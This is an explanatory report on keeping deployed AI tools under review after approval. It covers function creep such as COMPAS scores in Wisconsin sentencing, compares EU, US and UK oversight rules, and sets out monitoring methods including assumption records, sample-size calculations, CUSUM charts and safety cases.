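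The alert's sensitivity would still be 80%, as it was when the committee approved it. But the committee approved it as an extra warning, assuming that patients without an alert would get the usual care. Under the new arrangement they would get less care, so a patient the alert missed could be worse off than if the hospital had never bought it.

Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* (University of Oxford law faculty blog, July 2026) explains how a tool's role can change while its approval remains valid on paper. The people accountable for the tool may then be responsible for a role they never reviewed. For example, staff may start deferring to a tool that was only supposed to advise them, until their sign-off becomes a formality. They may use a model approved for summarising documents to rank documents instead, or a provider's update may change the tool's behaviour while the approval still refers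 to the original version.

Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", in which an organisation periodically checks that a tool still affects the same decision and carries the same risk as when it was approved. Boards would also treat significant updates, changes of provider and new links to other software as possible reasons to reopen an approval. The article's examples are hypothetical, so they can't show how common the problem is.

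Sometimes an AI tool's role changes without any event that could trigger a re-assessment. LSI describes recruiters who use a model to rank candidates "for convenience" and gradually stop challenging the order, until the ranking becomes the decision. The periodic re-assessments in Erpenbach's proposal would therefore matter even if an organisation reliably noticed every update.

### Risk scores in Wisconsin's courts

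COMPAS is a commercial tool that uses a questionnaire and criminal records to score how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its makers designed it to help corrections staff decide on treatment, supervision and parole. In Wisconsin, officials also put the scores in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

ProPublica reported in 2016 on a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail, but the judge saw that COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, had given the man a high score for future violent crime, and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing, Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testified that it was not designed for sentencing. The judge reduced the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

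When corrections staff use COMPAS to choose treatment, a person with a wrongly high score may have to attend a programme they don't need. In the tool's new role at sentencing, the same mistake can add months in prison. Evidence that COMPAS was accurate enough for choosing treatment was therefore not enough to justify using it to choose sentences.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS scores in sentencing. It ruled that judges could still see the scores but could not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the reports to carry warnings, including that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing and that staff must constantly monitor such tools and adjust them as populations change. The court did not order any particular agency to do that monitoring, so the ruling made no one accountable for it.

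Wisconsin used the scores fairly openly, although the term "function creep" sometimes suggests something underhand. Brennan told the hearing that he had initially wanted to stay away from the courts but later softened. Judges already estimate the risk of reoffending, and a tested score might do this better than intuition. Those are reasons to evaluate a tool for its new purpose before judges rely on it.

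### Five sets of rules

Laws and official guidance can specify who must act after a tool goes live and what obliges them to reassess it, both of which were missing from these examples. The table compares five sets of rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | Who must act | What starts a review | Who can stop the tool | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer | A suspected risk, a serious incident or a substantial modification | The deployer, which must suspend a risky system, and regulators | Most older systems, unless their design changes |
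| US federal AI policy | The agency using the AI | The agency's own schedule or a significant modification | The agency, which must stop non-compliant uses | Intelligence agencies and waived requirements |
| US medical-device law | Mainly the manufacturer | Reported harm, a malfunction or a significant change | The manufacturer, the hospital or the regulator | Exempt software and routine local checks |
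| US bank guidance | The bank | Poor performance, a new use or other changes | The bank | Generative AI, AI agents and most smaller banks |
| UK police guidance | The police force | A breached threshold, a regular interval or a concern | The force, under its chief constable | No fixed intervals or legal force of its own |

### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. *Article 72*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider also needs a written monitoring plan, for which the Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027.

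The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority, monitor the system using the provider's instructions, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents.

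These duties would make someone at both the provider and the hospital accountable for the invented alert, but they depend heavily on the provider's instructions. If the provider asks the hospital only to check that scores arrive on time, the hospital could follow every instruction without counting the patients the alert misses. Logs from the past six months would also not be enough to compare the alert's fourth year with its pilot.

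The law makes exceptions for some deployers. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data, so a provider may learn much less about how its tool performs in policing than in other fields.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer can also take on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This rule addresses some function creep. For example, a company that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system and be responsible for all the required testing and documentation.

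The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and assessed from the start don't count, even if the system continues to learn.

In many cases it will be hard to tell whether a change counts as a substantial modification. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), from an international law firm, lists the term among the concepts that the Act leaves unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from a Brussels think tank, reported in June 2026 that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the term. Retraining the invented alert on the hospital's own patients might count if it affected compliance and the provider had not planned for it. A change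 in the patients alone would not count, because nobody has modified the system.

### When the EU rules start to apply

The European Union's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | When the main duties apply |
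|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The European Union did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems. But this duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until the later dates. A regulator probably could not enforce the duty before then.

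The exemption for older systems matters because these are the tools most likely to have become routine. The regulation's introduction explains that the exemption applies to a type and model rather than to each copy. If the alert's provider sold the first copy in 2025 and never significantly changed the design, a private hospital could buy the same alert in 2031 without bringing it under the main rules. By then, the model might be relying on patient data that is ten years old.

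This could also discourage repairs, because a provider that redesigned an ageing model to correct its drift might have to meet the full requirements, which it could avoid by leaving the model alone. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since applying all the new rules to existing products at once could force hospitals to withdraw useful tools. Older medical software would still have some oversight, because EU device law has required manufacturers to monitor their products since 2021.

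### US federal agencies

The US has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for the government's own use of AI. Its April 2025 memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to take minimum precautions with high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both this Trump administration memo and an earlier one from the Biden administration to the same decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics. That shared history may make the basic approach more durable, although a later administration could still replace the memo.

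Before deploying a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that includes a schedule for re-assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it, so that an investigator years later knows whose decision it was. If the agency cannot see the provider's code or data, it must find another way to test the tool, such as by sending it cases and observing the results.

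After deployment, agencies must monitor the tool for changes in the system, its data and the context of its use. They must also plan to re-assess it after a "significant modification", which OMB defines broadly enough to include a change in the conditions of use that makes earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. If a Veterans Affairs hospital extended the alert to surgical wards, and the share of correct alerts fell from 47% to 25%, this would probably qualify even though the software had not changed. The EU's definition of a substantial modification would probably not cover the same change.

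Agencies had a year to document these precautions, and must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The tax agency, however, expected to finish its impact assessments about seven months late. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver can become easier to justify as an agency's work comes to depend on a tool, because it is easier to argue that stopping the tool would be such an impediment.

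The chief AI officer must recertify each waiver every year and cannot delegate this task, and the agency must publish a summary. But the officer's incentives may conflict, because the same official has to promote AI and decide when to relax the rules for it. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, quotes a White House fact sheet that describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

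The policy leaves other gaps. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum precautions, and so are pilots of limited size and duration. Tools that only follow rules written by people don't count as AI, which would exclude a tool like the thyroid reminder that failed in Boston. An agency may also decide that a tool is not high-impact because staff treat its output as one consideration among many. If staff later come to rely on it almost entirely, that decision will be wrong. The chief AI officer can revisit it but has no fixed date for doing so.

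### US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices mainly through their manufacturers. A manufacturer must generally report a death or serious injury to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to it. It must also report malfunctions that would likely cause such harm if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries connected with a device, usually within ten working days. If a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and tell hospitals to stop using it.

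This system works best when people can see that a device has failed. Staff can see that an infusion pump is broken, but the invented alert gives no sign when it misses a patient, so they may not realise there is anything to report. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a particular device after launch, but it doesn't routinely require every hospital to measure an AI device's accuracy on that hospital's patients. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how organisations should measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect drift, which suggests that it considered the question unsettled.

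A manufacturer also normally needs new authorisation for a change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. Because this rule would make frequent retraining slow, Congress allowed the FDA in December 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out changes in advance. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

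For the alert, a plan might let the provider retrain the model once a year, as long as each new version reaches at least 78% sensitivity and 88% specificity on an agreed set of test patients. The provider could release a version that scored 81% and 89% without asking the FDA again. If the next version reached only 75% sensitivity, the provider would have to keep the old one, improve the new one or apply for new authorisation.

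A change plan is a good way to prevent updates from escaping scrutiny, but it has a narrower purpose than re-assessment. Plans are optional, and they mainly govern changes that the manufacturer chooses to make. If the manufacturer never retrains the alert, the plan may have no effect even as the hospital's patients change. When the manufacturer does release a new version, tests on an agreed set of patients may not show how it performs at a particular hospital.

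Congress excluded from device law some software that supports health professionals' decisions, partly on the condition that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. It is hard to tell whether this exclusion covers a model that produces a risk score from dozens of inputs, and Epic's original sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. A private American hospital that uses such a model may still face claims of negligence or discrimination, but neither device law nor OMB's memo sets a schedule for checking the model.

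### US banks

Banks have managed the risks of statistical models for much longer than most hospitals have. From 2011 they followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for a review of each model at least once a year. In April 2026 three American bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which lets each bank decide when to check its models based on factors such as a model's purpose, how often it changes and how much the bank relies on it.

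The guidance advises banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes and to consider correcting or rebuilding the model if the results fall outside limits the bank has set. This includes models bought from vendors, even those whose code is secret. It also advises banks to arrange "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model critically and have enough influence to get it changed. That last condition addresses the kind of weakness seen at NASA, where internal safety staff depended on other people's tests.

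The guidance also covers function creep. A bank can give less attention to a model it considers immaterial, but should watch for conditions that would make it material. For example, a bank might build a model to price $5 million of loans and later apply it to $5 billion. The equations would be the same, but a 1% error would amount to $50 million instead of $50,000. For any use beyond the original one, the bank should consider further analysis and review its controls.

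The guidance is not enforceable. The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The same regulators had already limited how they can use guidance in general rules adopted in 2021, so dropping the annual review is the clearer loosening. It could free staff to examine the riskiest models more often, but it also removes a deadline for reviewing models that everyone takes for granted.

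The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for these systems themselves. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, by the consulting firm CRA, reported in July 2026 that the regulators still planned to ask for information about such systems.

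### British police

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, gives the most direct instructions on what should happen once a tool becomes routine. Its *Ongoing monitoring*, written for forces that have adopted an AI tool "as business-as-usual", advises them to appoint a product manager to watch for drift and follow up weaknesses found during testing. The invented hospital lost roughly this role when the analyst moved to another project.

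Forces should also set triggers, meaning events or measured values chosen in advance that oblige them to re-assess a tool. If a tool breaches one of the force's thresholds, staff should review and retest it and refer it back to the ethics committee. Even without a breach, the force should retrain and retest the tool at regular intervals, more often for riskier tools. Thresholds cover only what the force already measures, so it is sensible to add regular tests, which can reveal problems nobody had thought to track.

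The College tells forces to watch for supplier upgrades and to plan for switching a tool off, including the effects on other systems. It makes chief constables accountable for the tools they authorise. It reminds officers that humans make the decisions and that officers keep their own legal and professional responsibilities. Those responsibilities could turn an officer into a moral crumple zone if the force provided poor training or too little time, but the College also makes the chief constable answerable for those conditions.

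The guidance gives no numbers for the thresholds or intervals, so a force could set a threshold that its tool would almost never breach. The guidance is also advisory, so a force that ignored it would not necessarily break the law. But the equality duty in the South Wales case is binding and continues for as long as a force uses a tool. A force that had never retested its software would struggle to show a court that it was still meeting that duty.

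### Making approvals expire

Under most of these rules, a tool stays in use unless somebody notices a reason to stop it. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes reversing this for government AI that poses a high risk to human rights. Approvals would expire on a set date unless officials renewed them. Each approval would also cover only a specified use, and officials would have to re-assess and reauthorise the tool before using it for anything else.

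OMB already has a similar rule for its waivers, which must be certified again every year, but not for the AI tools themselves. A two-year sunset clause would have required a decision on the invented alert long before the new medical director arrived. Someone would have had to sign the renewal and be accountable for the evidence behind it.

An expiry date can also cause harm if a hospital has to switch off a useful alert because its only analyst is ill when the renewal is due. A short extension with a named person responsible for it would reduce that risk. It is more likely that a busy committee will renew the approval by attaching the old pilot report, so the rules for renewal would need to require new measurements from the wards where staff now use the alert.

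## How re-assessment after deployment is done

A hospital can renew approval of its alert on fresh evidence only if someone knows what to measure and which results would require action. The best time to settle this is when the hospital accepts the tool, while staff still remember their assumptions. For each assumption, they write down an indicator that would show whether it still holds, a threshold, the person responsible and the action to take. Staff then measure the indicators regularly and investigate any that cross their thresholds. Someone then decides whether to renew the tool's approval, restrict its use, repair it or withdraw it.

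### A record for the hospital alert

The invented hospital could have filled in this record on the day it accepted the alert.

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% of patients deteriorate | Share who deteriorate each quarter | Below 7% or above 13% | Data analyst | Recalculate the predictive value and reset the alert |
| The alert catches 80% of them | Number caught among the last 109 who deteriorated | 80 or fewer | Data analyst | Investigate within two weeks |
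| A score of 30% means a 30% risk | Outcomes of the last 100 patients who scored 25–35% | Fewer than 20 or more than 40 deteriorate | Data analyst | Recalibrate the scores |
| The software is the version from the pilot | Scores for 500 stored past patients, rerun monthly and after every update | Any score changes | IT lead | Hold the update and repeat the accuracy test |
| Nurses notice 12 of every 20 patients the alert misses | Yearly test on past charts with the alert off | Fewer than 9 of 20 on average | Senior nurse | Find the cause and consider restoring the night round |
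| Patients without an alert get the usual care | Bed transfers and yearly interviews with ward staff | Any ward gives less care because no alert has fired | Medical director | Stop the practice and assess the new use |

The thresholds allow for chance variation. If the hospital sees 1,000 patients a quarter and the true deterioration rate is 10%, the measured rate will almost always fall between 7% and 13%. When the new surgical wards brought the rate down to 4%, the first row would have led to action within about three months.

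Because the thresholds stay fixed, a committee can't get used to a slow decline by comparing each year with the one before. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed reference of this kind in software that manages updates to medical AI. A sepsis model's sensitivity fell from 72.3% to 70.2%, still above the software's minimum of 66%. But the software allowed a fall of only 1.5 points from the original figure, so it sent the new version for clinical review. The researchers caused the fall by contaminating the training data, so the test shows only that the rule works as written. A hospital with 100 deteriorating patients couldn't use such a narrow margin, because chance alone typically moves its result by about 4 points.

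A real record would name people as well as their job titles. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), some organisations give each model three joint owners: a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional. This makes sense because few people understand the clinical, data science and IT sides of a tool all at once.

### From a breached threshold to a decision

Measurements have little value if nobody has to act on them. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework used at Stanford Health Care that requires specific actions when an AI system does not behave as intended. Staff monitor whether each system runs properly, how well it performs and what effect it has, and managers use the results to decide which systems to update, modify or retire.

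Suppose the invented hospital finds that its alert caught only 76 of the last 109 deteriorating patients, or 70%. The analyst first checks that the review used the pilot's definition of deterioration and method of counting alerts, since a change in either can look like drift. Rerunning the software on the 500 stored patient records gives the same scores as before, so the software has probably not changed. The analyst then separates the results by ward.

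| Wards | Deteriorated | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 73 | 59 | 81% |
| Surgical | 36 | 17 | 47% |
| All | 109 | 76 | 70% |

An alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would almost never catch as few as 17 of 36 cases, so this result is very unlikely to be a chance finding from comparing many groups. The alert still works on the kind of ward where the hospital tested it but works badly on the wards added later.

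The committee could therefore renew the approval for medical wards only. Before turning the alert off on the surgical wards, it should restore the senior nurse's round there, because even a poor alert was catching 17 patients. It could also ask the provider to retrain the alert on surgical patients. Withdrawing the alert from every ward would make sense if the fault affected all of them and the provider couldn't fix it.

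*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the root cause of a failure before retraining the model. For example, if a laboratory has started sending results in the wrong units, a model retrained on those results will learn the error, and its predictions may fail again once the laboratory corrects the units. The paper also recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, and a plan for returning to the previous version.

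A repaired tool is in effect a new one and needs its own test. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a silent trial, in which a model runs on current patients but staff do not see its predictions. A hospital could run a retrained model this way for a few months and compare its predictions with what happened to the patients.

Afdideh and colleagues' software makes separate decisions about a tool's new version and the version already in use. It can approve the new version, approve it with conditions, send it for clinical review or reject it, and it can raise an alarm about the current one. The worst combination is a rejected update and an alarm, because the hospital then has no version it can safely use, so staff need to know in advance how they would work without the tool.

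### Four ways to time a review

| Type of review | What starts it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | A date in the calendar | Faults that appear soon after the last review |
| Triggered | A named event or a breached threshold | Changes that nobody named or measured |
| Continuous monitoring | Nothing, because measurement never stops | New uses of the tool, and faults in anything unmeasured |
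| Expiring approval | The end date of the approval | Faults before that date, and any fault the renewal rules don't require staff to look for |

Suppose the hospital reviews the alert every January and opens its surgical wards in April. The scheduled review would find the problem nine months later. A review triggered by "any new type of ward" would start before the first surgical patient arrived. Staff who continuously monitored the number of alerts would see a fall, but they could take it as good news. If the approval expired two years after acceptance, the hospital would eventually have to decide whether to renew it, but perhaps only after many months of poor performance.

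Triggers are the fastest of the four, but they only catch problems that somebody has foreseen. When the bed managers move patients who have no alert to wards with fewer nurses, the software, the patient mix and the accuracy figures all stay the same, so a scheduled review that includes staff interviews is more likely to uncover this. Continuous monitoring also produces false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 indicators every month at the usual 5% significance level, about one a month will look wrong by chance, and staff may come to ignore the warnings.

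Combining the methods seems best. The hospital could check the alert's inputs monthly and its outcomes quarterly, re-assess it whenever it is updated or introduced in a new ward, and let the approval expire after two years. But there is little evidence on the right intervals. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists the best frequency of monitoring among the open questions, after three workshops and a review of 87 papers.

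### What to measure

The most direct check is to compare the tool's outputs with what happened to patients, including those who triggered no alert. Successful treatment can make a useful alert look inaccurate. Clinicians can partly correct for this by reading a sample of charts with the alerts hidden and judging which patients were becoming ill before treatment.

**Calibration.** An average over everyone can hide a large error in a small group. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded each prediction made by AI models in four health systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, a model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. At other times of day, the model predicted too many missed appointments. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of 2.9 million predictions, so they would barely affect the overall figures.

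Staff should measure accuracy separately for groups such as men and women, or older and younger patients. In intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern, Switzerland, Noori and colleagues found that a model predicting circulatory failure had an AUROC of 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. When the model predicted respiratory failure, its AUROC was 0.97 for patients under 50 and 0.82 for those 65 or over. Only 64 of the 212 patients were women, so the difference between the sexes is uncertain.

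An override rate is the share of outputs that staff reject or ignore. A sudden rise may mean that the tool has become worse, and a fall towards zero may mean that people have stopped checking. But staff sometimes ignore correct alerts. In Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues studied a model that warned when tetanus patients were getting worse. Clinicians were more likely to judge that an alert reflected real illness when the patient was more severely ill, yet they ignored more of the alerts about the sickest patients, perhaps because they already knew how ill those patients were. The study had only 15 patients, but it shows why override rates should be read alongside a sample of outcomes.

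**Planted test cases.** The 500 stored patients are a simple test of the software, because the hospital knows what scores they should get. Planted errors can also test people, as when Anthropic showed its testers a dangerous command. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes that an organisation should count human review as a safeguard only after measuring it with planted errors at a realistic workload. The organisation would measure how many errors reviewers catch, how often they overrule a correct output and how quickly they raise a problem. On the wards, a planted error could harm a patient, so the hospital should use simulated records. The errors also need to resemble real ones, or nurses will learn to recognise the test.

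**Reviewer rotation.** A reviewer who has read the same report for three years may stop questioning how the analyst produced it, so it helps to bring in someone new. But two people can judge the same charts differently, which can make a change of reviewer look like a change in the tool. Before the handover, the outgoing and incoming reviewers should both read the same charts, perhaps 30 of them, and compare their answers.

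**Unaided performance.** The hospital also needs to know what its nurses can do without the alert, to detect deskilling and to judge whether it could safely switch the alert off. It should run the chart test at acceptance, since later scores mean little without a baseline. Later tests should include some nurses who joined after the alert arrived.

### How many patients a review needs

Small reviews often miss real declines. Suppose the hospital wants to check whether the alert's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%. It chooses a one-sided test at the 5% level, so if sensitivity is still 80%, the test will wrongly signal a fall about one time in 20. It also wants 80% power, so that the test will detect a real fall to 70% four times in five.

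The number of deteriorating patients it needs, n, is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / (0.80 − 0.70)]²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The square roots measure how much the result for a single patient varies when sensitivity is 80% and when it is 70%. The numerator is about 1.044. Dividing it by 0.10 gives 10.44, and squaring that gives about 109 patients. The threshold in the hospital's record is 80, so the hospital would investigate if the alert had caught 80 or fewer of the 109 patients.

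Only some patients deteriorate, so the hospital has to follow many more than 109. At the pilot's rate of 10% it needs 109 / 0.10, or about 1,090 patients. At the later rate of 4% it needs 109 / 0.04, or about 2,725. A smaller fall takes far more patients to detect:

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Deteriorating patients needed | All patients, at a 10% rate | All patients, at a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
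| 60% | 29 | 290 | 725 |
| 70% | 109 | 1,090 | 2,725 |
| 75% | 419 | 4,190 | 10,475 |

If 4% of 1,000 patients a quarter deteriorate, the hospital would need about eight months to collect enough cases to detect a fall to 70%, and more than two and a half years to detect a fall to 75%. To test men and women separately with the same power, it would need 109 deteriorating patients of each sex.

*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) examines how many patients a tool has to misclassify before anyone can detect a decline. In an example where the review comes after 109 patients with the condition, an alert with 70% sensitivity would miss about 33 of them, compared with 22 at 80%, so about 11 extra patients would be missed before the review. A hospital that finds this unacceptable could pool its data with similar hospitals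 or accept more false alarms.

The calculation treats 80% as a fixed standard. If the hospital wants to know whether performance has changed since the pilot, it also has to allow for uncertainty in the pilot's result. Comparing two samples of equal size with the same test would take about 231 deteriorating patients in each, and the pilot had only 100.

A hospital can follow 2,725 patients without reading all their charts. If it already records every emergency transfer to intensive care and every cardiac arrest, an analyst can find most deteriorating patients with a database query. Reading a small random sample of charts works less well. At the 4% rate, 8 of every 872 patients without an alert deteriorate, so reading 100 of their charts would find about one missed patient.

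### Control charts

Even if nothing has changed, an analyst who runs a test at the 5% significance level every quarter has a 46% chance of at least one false signal over 12 independent quarterly tests. Control charts, which factories have used since the 1920s, deal with this by setting wider limits or by adding up evidence over time.

The simplest control chart plots each quarter's result with limits three standard deviations from the expected value. Suppose 40 patients deteriorate each quarter. With 80% sensitivity, the alert should miss 8 of them, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the chart signals when it misses 16 or more. This works well for sudden failures. But if sensitivity falls to 70%, the alert will miss about 12 patients a quarter, and the chart will signal in only about one quarter in nine.

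A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, lasting changes. The analyst first finds the midpoint between the expected 8 misses and the 12 that would cause concern, which is 10. Each quarter, the analyst subtracts 10 from the number of misses and adds the result to a running total, which can't go below zero. If the total passes 5, the analyst investigates.

| Quarter | Missed patients | Added to total | Running total |
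|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 6, so investigate |

None of these quarters looks alarming by itself. A lower limit would give a signal sooner but cause more false alarms.

At the Bern hospital, Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to track the gap in accuracy between men and women over successive 18-day periods. The total briefly reached 0.231, just above the warning limit of 0.225, and then fell. They concluded that small patient numbers in some periods probably caused the rise. A control chart signal is a reason to investigate, though some investigations will find nothing wrong.

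### When outcomes arrive late or never

A ward usually learns within a few days whether a patient has deteriorated, so it can check predictions of deterioration quickly. A model that predicts death within six months is harder to monitor, because nobody can fully score this month's predictions until six months have passed. Any accuracy figure therefore describes the tool as it was half a year ago. Some outcomes, such as whether a scan showed a tumour, also take a specialist's time to establish.

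Meanwhile, staff can watch for indirect signs, such as changes in the model's inputs or in the distribution of its scores. These signs are available immediately, but Andersen and colleagues warn that their relation to accuracy is highly unpredictable. Noori and colleagues describe an example from Clalit Health Services in Israel, which used a model to choose which chronically ill patients nurses should follow up. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one blood measurement, which staff traced to a new test kit introduced that March. The shift was real, but researchers who simulated its effect on the model found that it mattered very little. After 18 months, it would have changed the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients.

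Input checks also need enough patients. Afdideh and colleagues tested whether their software could tell patients at one American hospital from patients at another. With batches of 25, its drift score ranked a batch from the other hospital higher 82% of the time. With batches of 500, it detected every change of hospital at the threshold set in advance and gave no false alarms. The score compares only the inputs, so it would not detect a change in the risk associated with a given pulse and blood pressure.

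Another approach is to flag individual predictions that seem doubtful. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) describes a method that warns radiologists in real time when there is low confidence in an AI tool's reading of a brain scan for bleeding. This can help with that patient, but a reading can be wrong even when confidence is high.

Excluding cases with missing data from a model's evaluation can hide where it fails. The Bern model's developers had checked whether it depended too much on how often doctors ordered tests, and found only a small effect. But they had excluded moments with missing blood pressure or lactate measurements. In live use, the average predicted risk fell from 18% to 1% as the last lactate result aged from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. A doctor could easily have mistaken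 this drop, which mostly reflected old data, for a sign of recovery.

A hospital can at least calculate how much missing outcomes could change its results. Suppose the alert caught 84 of 109 patients known to have deteriorated, and another 10 patients without an alert were transferred to another hospital and not followed up. If none of the 10 deteriorated, sensitivity was 77%. If all of them did, it was 84 out of 119, or 71%. A 75% standard falls between these results, so the analyst should telephone the other hospital to find out what happened to the 10 patients.

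### Iterative assessment for military AI

Most triggers depend on a change in the tool or its surroundings, but sometimes people learn something new about a tool when neither has changed. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, makes a proposal to address this problem. In one of its hypothetical cases, autonomous drones mistake civilians for targets when they see a pattern on local clothing from a certain angle. The fault was there from the start, so a rule that requires a new review only after a modification would not require one here.

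International law requires many states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, and they often treat this review as a single check before adoption. Kwik proposes continuing the review during use and always treating its findings as provisional. Reviewers would collect data from operations without waiting for complaints, and could add restrictions or revoke approval.

Such a review could take months, so commanders would also assess the system during operations. They would track harm to civilians and share reports with one another and with their superiors. A platoon commander who sees one error may dismiss it as an accident, but reports from several platoons could reveal a pattern. The commanders would then act on the broadest plausible explanation. If they knew only that the errors involved local civilians, they could stop using the drones wherever such civilians might be present. It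 would be reckless to assume, without testing, that the civilians' clothing caused the errors and to keep using the drones near people in plain clothes.

Armed forces have tried parts of this. NATO's procedure for selecting and attacking targets ends with an assessment phase, and under American doctrine, units are supposed to learn from incidents that harm civilians. Kwik cites research showing that American assessments after attacks often lack resources and complete data, and mostly focus on whether the attack achieved its military aim. The full framework remains a recommendation. It can't prevent the first accident, and it depends on commanders having the time and means to find out whom they hit.

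### Safety cases updated in use

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the invented alert, the main claim might be that patients are at least as safe with it as without it. The supporting claims might be that it catches 80% of deteriorating patients, that nurses respond in time and that patients without an alert still get the usual care. The assumption record lists similar points, but a safety case must also include the reasons they are enough to support the main claim.

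Staff keep the argument current by linking each claim to a measurement. If sensitivity falls below its threshold, they mark the claim that depends on it as unsupported and work out whether the main claim still holds. In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" of this kind for the most advanced AI models, and worked through an example about models that could assist cyberattacks.

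Other industries have long used safety cases. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and operators must review them thoroughly at least every five years. But preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. They had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. There is little evidence yet on whether updated safety cases make AI tools safer in use.

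### A register of evidence validity

Srivastava's paper, published in November 2026, proposes an Evidence Validity Register. Each entry covers one piece of evidence behind an approval. Staff record the claim it supports, the test and its conditions, the exact version and settings, an owner, the remaining uncertainty, a review date and the events that would invalidate the evidence. An approval can't last longer than the evidence it relies on.

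The register's main idea is that a change should invalidate only the evidence it affects. For each entry, staff list the components on which the evidence depends and how much each one matters. When a component changes, they look up the consequence:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | Someone confirms that it still holds | Staff repeat the test | The evidence no longer counts |
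| Somewhat | Nothing | Someone confirms that it still holds | Staff repeat the test |
| Only slightly | Nothing | Nothing | Someone confirms that it still holds |

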